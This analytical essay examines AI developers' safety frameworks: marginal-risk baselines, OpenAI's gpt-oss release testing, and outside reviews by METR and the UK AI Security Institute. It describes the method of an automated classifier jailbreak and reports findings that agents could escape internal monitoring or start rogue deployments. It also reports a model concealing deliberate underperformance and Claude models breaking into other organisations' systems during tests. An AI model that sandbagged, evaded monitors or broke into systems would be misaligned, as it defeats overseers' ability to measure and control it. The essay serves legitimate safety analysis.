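A claim about added risk needs a baseline, the situation to which the developer compares the model. OpenAI uses two baselines. A model reaches High in biology when it gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, a fixed baseline that predates capable chatbots. When the Safety Advisory Group later decides whether the safeguards suffice, it may count the models that other companies have on the market at the time, so the second baseline changes as those companies release new models.

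Company B's model by itself adds two attacks a year compared with 2021, so B would have to treat it as dangerous, even though it adds only 0.1 a year to a market that already contains A's model. If OpenAI had used a moving baseline for the threshold as well, B's model would not have counted as High, and B would have needed no special safeguards. The fixed baseline prevents a dangerous ability from becoming acceptable just because it has become common.

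The two baselines can still conflict. OpenAI's fixed threshold requires staff to build safeguards and write a report, but the Advisory Group could find fairly weak safeguards sufficient if it gives enough weight to rivals' releases. How much protection the threshold guarantees therefore depends on how the group uses the moving baseline, which OpenAI does not explain.

Google and Meta combine fixed and moving comparisons in a similar way. Google measures the extra harm in its misuse thresholds against a baseline without generative AI, then considers current rival models when judging release. Meta's framework covers a danger only if nobody could bring it about in the same way without general-purpose AI.

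Meta's earlier policy, the *Frontier AI Framework*, based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. A model can hardly do that if a rival already offers the same help, so company B's release would have passed easily. Meta's current framework rates a model High if it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, as both A's model and B's could. Part of its definition of Critical still uses "uniquely enable."

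A fixed baseline becomes harder to test over time. To measure how much a model helps relative to 2021, researchers need a comparison group that works without AI, but ordinary search engines now return answers written by language models. Using a fixed baseline also attributes to the newest model some harm that would happen without it. These problems are reasons to report the moving comparison too, but weak reasons to drop the fixed one, because only the fixed one shows how far total risk has risen.

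### OpenAI's open-weight models

Marginal risk matters most when a company publishes a model's weights, since few safeguards still work afterward. In August 2025, OpenAI faced the decision whether to publish weights for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. It described its assessment in the models' system card and a research paper.

If OpenAI is going to release a model's weights, its framework calls for testers to fine-tune the model (train it further), because an attacker could do the same. Its researchers therefore tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could, which they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they gathered tasks related to creating a threat and trained the model on them by trial and reward, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which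 a hacker breaks into a system to find hidden text.

OpenAI's researchers then compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a model available only through OpenAI's own products, which the company had judged to be below High in both areas. The fine-tuned model did worse overall. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High either, even after the researchers had trained it with some of the best methods in the industry. The researchers also compared the fine-tuned model with open models from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these came close to matching it. OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological abilities of open models but would not substantially advance them.

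Only the comparison with the open models is an argument from marginal risk. The comparison with o3 is about absolute risk, and OpenAI's framework would have allowed the release on that ground alone. That makes the case stronger than one relying on rivals' models, but it depends on o3 having been safely below the threshold. The margin was not wide, since OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and in July it had begun treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution.

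The marginal comparison may have overstated the risk that gpt-oss added, because OpenAI gave its own model specialised training but tested the others as their developers had released them. Similar training might have improved those models too. The comparison may also have understated the added risk, because different models came close to gpt-oss on different tests. An attacker who had to switch between three models would be slightly worse off than one with a single model that did everything well.

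The baseline of available open models has since risen. Moonshot AI published Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3.2 a month later, and both outperformed the open models of that summer on general tests of reasoning. Those results don't establish that the newer models give more help with biology, though general reasoning ability is useful there. A company that repeated OpenAI's comparison after those releases could have published a more capable model than gpt-oss and still concluded that it added little risk. It could also have counted gpt-oss as part of the baseline.

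Nobody can withdraw published weights, so this baseline can only go up. The comparison with rivals would permit each further small increase in risk. OpenAI's other test would eventually forbid one, because it rates a model High if it gives novices meaningful help compared with 2021, however many other models do the same. A developer that requires a model to pass both tests has a limit that doesn't depend on what competitors release.

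### A race to the bottom?

Critics objected at once when OpenAI introduced its clause about rivals. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) quote Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said that competitive pressure governed the company's decisions and that OpenAI was signalling that nothing it said about safety was "carved in stone".

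OpenAI anticipated the charge and says it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid such a race. Suppose company A's safeguards stop half of all attacks and company B's stop 95%. Under a clause like OpenAI's, B could lower its safeguards until they stopped, say, 55%. A could not then use B to justify going lower, because B would still be more protective. Companies that follow the clause therefore can't keep lowering their safeguards indefinitely in response to each other.

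But they can all fall to just above the level of the least careful company with a comparable model. If a third developer published a model with no safeguards, B could meet the condition with safeguards that stopped almost nothing. B would then be relying on its promise not to meaningfully increase the overall risk, and on its own estimate of that increase. A stricter clause could add a minimum, such as "never below 90%", regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic's promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections is a minimum of this kind for known chemical and biological weapons.

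Estimating the increase is difficult because it is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. Company B's 0.1 comes from subtracting 3 from 3.1, and nobody can estimate either number to within a tenth. Some of the uncertainty cancels out when both estimates are wrong in the same direction, for example because they assume too few attackers. But errors about the new model's capabilities, which a developer knows least about before release, do not cancel. The uncertainty also makes it easier for developers to play down added risk, a temptation Williams and Freund warned about.

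### Small steps that add up

Even when developers estimate the risk each release adds honestly and accurately, the total risk can become too high. Suppose company A's model is available and three attacks a year succeed. Twenty more releases follow, each slightly more capable or easier to misuse than the last, and each adds 0.1 successful attacks a year. If every developer allows a release to add up to 0.2, all twenty pass. Successful attacks rise from three a year to five, although nobody decided to accept five.

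This happens because the baseline resets after each release. To prevent it, developers would have to agree on a limit for the total added risk, measured from a fixed point, and divide it among themselves, as aircraft regulators divide allowable risk among possible system failures. A single company can do part of this by adding up the risk from its own releases since a fixed date, but it can't control how much risk other companies add.

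### Would one company's caution reduce the total?

In the example, if company B refuses to release, it prevents one attack a decade but gives up whatever good its model would have done. Its customers may also move to A, whose model has no safeguards. Google similarly argues that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause for much the same reason.

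The argument from small added risk is sound when a rival's model already exists, is as capable as the new one and will remain available. Those conditions are fairly demanding. A rival that runs its model on its own servers can fix weak safeguards later, so a company that publishes weights because of that weakness makes a temporary problem permanent. OpenAI was right to compare gpt-oss with models whose weights were already public.

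A developer with the most capable model has no comparable rival model to point to, so the marginal risk of release is nearly the same as the absolute risk. OpenAI was in that position if Astra was the first model anywhere to reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity. Marginal-risk arguments are therefore weakest for the models that most need safeguards, unless the developer also counts models that rivals have not released yet.

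The second version of Anthropic's policy allowed this argument even when a rival was only "on track" to pass a threshold. But a rival's later release does not cancel the risk of an earlier one. If company A's model would add two attacks a year and A expects B to publish an equivalent model in six months, releasing now adds one attack before B's release makes A's added risk small. Waiting also gives defenders a head start, as Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview did.

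Expectations about rivals can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose neither A nor B has released anything, and each believes that the other is about to. Each calculates that its own model will add only 0.1 attacks a year, so both release. Both predictions come true, and together the companies add 2.1 attacks a year. Anthropic now defines marginal risk in terms of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This is a better test, but whether a rival's release is unavoidable depends partly on what Anthropic does.

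One solution is for a developer to promise to be careful if its competitors are. Anthropic made such promises in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and kept the appendix containing them in version 3.4. They concern models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match their overall protection, and delay development and deployment until it has done so. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will require itself to make the same kind of argument, and delay as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

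In the most likely case, which lies between these two, some competitors are careful and at least one is not. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, so one careless developer is enough to free it from the commitment. Anthropic also needs evidence about its rivals' safeguards, which they may not want to share. OpenAI needs the same kind of evidence, because its clause requires it to "rigorously confirm" what a rival has failed to do. OpenAI may change that clause as it rewrites its framework, which Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

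## Who checks the judgment, and what have they found?

Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals and OpenAI's clause about careless ones both require a company to know how good another company's safeguards are, which is difficult. The public has the same difficulty with every developer. In most frameworks, the developer writes the standard, gathers the evidence and decides whether the standard is met. Outsiders can check some of this work, but what they find depends largely on what the developer lets them see.

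| Access | Who has it | What they can judge | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Researchers, rating groups, journalists | Whether the argument holds together | Companies withhold much of the evidence |
| Safeguards to attack | UK AI Security Institute, private red-teamers | How much effort a jailbreak takes | A test may not cover every route to the model |
| Unpublished reports | METR | Whether the fuller evidence supports the rating | The company chooses what goes into the report |
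| Staff-like or on-site access | METR at Anthropic; four assessors at OpenAI | Whether the company's account matches its records | The company can redact findings |
| Legal audit | Auditors under Illinois law, from 2028 | Whether a developer meets its legal duties | Nobody has done one yet |

### What critics find in the published documents

Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety practices, reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He found that the companies often reported strong model performance on biology and hacking tests, then concluded that the model was not dangerous without explaining how the results supported this. He also thought that they had not tried hard enough to draw out the models' full abilities, and had published too little for outsiders to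 tell how much this mattered.

Stein-Perlman's complaint was about capability tests, but it applies equally to safeguards. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI joined Anthropic in saying that their best models might give dangerous help with biology. Their safety claims then depended on the protections around the models, and readers needed an argument that those protections were enough. OpenAI's published case for Astra gives refusal rates but no pass marks, and it still leaves out the step that Stein-Perlman was asking for.

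SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have reached only 52%, so much of the shortfall is industry-wide. Almost no company had stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate.

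The Future of Life Institute grades companies on a broader set of practices, including what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or lower. No company scored above a D on planning for existential risks. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish or tell the graders, so a company that has good safeguards but documents them poorly would do badly. They are better evidence of how open a company is than of how hard its models are to misuse.

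Developers have released some models without a public argument that their safeguards were sufficient. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a model card until some weeks later, and sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its safety documentation in August. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model. California's law has since narrowed this gap by requiring large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, though the summary can still lack detail.

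### What the UK institute finds when it attacks

The UK AI Security Institute can test claims about misuse directly because developers let its staff attack their safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though some systems had become much harder to break. Its experts needed about ten minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later.

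Seven hours is a large improvement on ten minutes, but an expert could still find a jailbreak in one working day and then share it. Both facts matter in deciding whether the safeguards are sufficient.

Progress was also uneven. Safeguards held up best where developers had added extra layers, mostly against biological misuse, and less well against other kinds of harmful request. More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak, so developers can't assume that safeguards will improve as capabilities do. Astra later showed the same difference between domains, refusing more jailbreak prompts on biology than on hacking.

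In February 2026, researchers at the institute described an automated attack in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. The only feedback it needs from each attempt is whether the classifier blocked the request. It works through intermediate targets, from easy to hard, and concentrates on those where a small change to the attack is most likely to change the classifier's decision. It produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which had withstood thousands of hours of human attack, and also beat the classifier that screened requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.

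This weakens any argument that measures safety in hours of human labour, because a program can do the work. However, the attack triggers a great many blocks, and the researchers concluded that developers need to watch for patterns across large numbers of requests. Against this kind of attacker, account monitoring and bans may matter more than a better classifier.

### Why did METR agree that the risk was low?

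The risk of misaligned action is harder for outsiders to test because it concerns what a model might do inside the company that built it. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on this risk several times, using material the public did not see. Each time, it agreed that the risk was low or very low, often for reasons other than the ones Anthropic stressed.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the report partly because of Claude Opus 4's limited abilities. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, called several of the supporting claims weak, and based some of its confidence on the weeks in which people had already used the model without serious trouble. That evidence exists only after release, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to release a model.

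In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of its models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, in which it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR objected that the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and people are known to be bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

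The October review examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that the claim was correct. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

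The reason for a low rating determines how long the rating will last. Suppose two companies each think there is a 5% chance that their model has a harmful aim they haven't noticed. Company A's model has only a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and its safeguards would fail half the time. Company B's model has a 50% chance of being able to, but its safeguards would fail only 1% of the time. The two risks are equal:

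A: 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.025%

B: 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.025%

If both companies' new models are certainly able to cause a catastrophe, A's risk rises a hundredfold, to 2.5%, while B's only doubles, to 0.05%. METR's review suggests that Anthropic was closer to A. The example makes B look slightly safer than it would be, because a more capable model would probably also be better at getting around the safeguards.

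Anthropic's own wording fits this reading. In its August report, Anthropic claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, but that if it did exist, the company's safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The limitations listed in the report include that models might have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, and that abilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

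Developers who argue that a model is safe because its abilities are limited need good measurements of those abilities, and these measurements are getting worse. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest tests no longer show gains between models. Astra also successfully hid deliberate underperformance when OpenAI told it to, which makes low scores harder to trust.

METR acknowledged that its review was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues called it "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it asked for no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

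Anthropic had also asked one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, to review the draft, with access to internal documents, Slack channels and code. In a 24-minute review, the model declared its conflict of interest and called the section largely faithful to the record. It also criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and said Anthropic could have published an abstracted account of an important incident instead of redacting it completely. The Next Web reports that Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. A developer's own model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, but in this case it broadly agreed with METR.

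In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Since February, Anthropic's policy has left it to the company to decide whether its models have crossed that threshold, so METR's disagreement doesn't oblige it to act.

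### Evaluators inside the building

Reviewers who only read a report depend on the company to know what belongs in it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to be embedded in the company. Outside tests have often covered only the finished model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testing the model cannot show whether those procedures are adequate.

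METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that in a later pilot, METR found several ways in which agents could escape OpenAI's internal monitoring. According to the same article, OpenAI says it has since fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

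In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let assessors work on site. Anthropic and other companies had signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had promised more than that.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
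| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed for each assessor |
| Can the company stop a report? | No | No, but it can ask for a delay |
| Can it redact? | Yes, narrowly | Yes, confidential information |

Anthropic gave the METR team equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that the company cannot veto the team's findings, a change from the terms of METR's October review.

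OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which six people will examine whether models try to subvert the systems meant to control them or their successors. They will look at training, evaluations and internal use, and at whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the company's protocols, which also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

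Sam Altman had said in September that OpenAI would give outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to run the programme, but argued that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, because an assessor with a fixed scope can answer the agreed question well but is unlikely to come across a gap nobody was looking for, such as Anthropic's contractor filters.

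Deep access also doesn't guarantee that the public sees the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep information from competitors. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Apollo negotiated a similar right with OpenAI to explain the limits of its work. Readers of such a report have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement because METR isn't selling the model, but other experts still can't check how METR interpreted the evidence. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

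Preparing for an outside check can itself uncover problems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had given the models real internet access, although their instructions described a simulation. While collecting transcripts to share with METR in August, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

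### What the companies answer

Companies mainly reply that they can't publish everything. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some information would help malicious users and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It presents embedded evaluators as the solution, because they can see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. This is a better answer for attack details than for commercial secrets, where the company benefits from the secrecy while the public bears the risk.

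Checking also takes time that companies say they don't have. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought two of Claude's criticisms deserved a fuller response but published the August report without one. Apollo had three days with Astra before its release. Developers could avoid much of this problem by involving reviewers earlier, as the embedded programmes are supposed to do, but they would then have to pay for staff and secure workspaces throughout development.

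Qualified reviewers are also scarce. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of AI models can go wrong, and who neither hold equity in the company nor depend on it for money. Few organisations meet both conditions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. The EU's Code of Practice allows for the shortage by excusing developers from outside evaluation if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none.

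METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. This could make the two companies easier to compare, but a mistake in METR's methods would affect the judgment of both. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would let a second group check the first group's results.

Amodei defended Anthropic more broadly in a reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces. He welcomed harsh scrutiny and listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, including strict biology filters and the delay to Mythos. He defended the weaker commitments in version 3 of the policy as necessary flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled some things better, including a letter to Congress that blamed the break-ins on misconfiguration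 rather than misaligned goals, a claim the company later walked back. Costly measures are evidence that a company takes safety seriously, but they don't establish whether a particular set of safeguards is enough. The letter also shows that a company's first account of its own failure may be too favourable.

### Audits that a company can't decline

The embedded programmes are voluntary, so a company could end them. An Illinois law signed in July, SB 315, will instead require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law with this requirement. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028, and developers will have released many more models by then.

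The audits' value will depend on the standard auditors apply. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own framework could have discovered the lapse in Anthropic's contractor filters. The same auditor might be unable to judge compliance with a framework that requires only "sufficient" safeguards, because it sets no threshold to check against. METR's reviews address the harder question of whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion, and a useful audit would have to cover both questions.

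Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can already demand an outside audit of a Risk Report, but as of August it had not done so.

### Tightening safeguards after release

In April 2026, Anthropic began running its biological classifiers on contractors' traffic, ending an eleven-month lapse in coverage. Its monitors had no data to check while logging was off, and the February Risk Report had not covered the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

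That same month, an outsider told Anthropic about another problem on those platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. These models included Mythos Preview, which the contractors could access for about two weeks without any blocking biological classifiers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day.

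Anthropic responded quickly, but the access had been open for several weeks before the tip. For these two failures, discovery took far longer than repair, so a safeguards report that relies on quick repairs should give the time to discovery as well as the time to repair.
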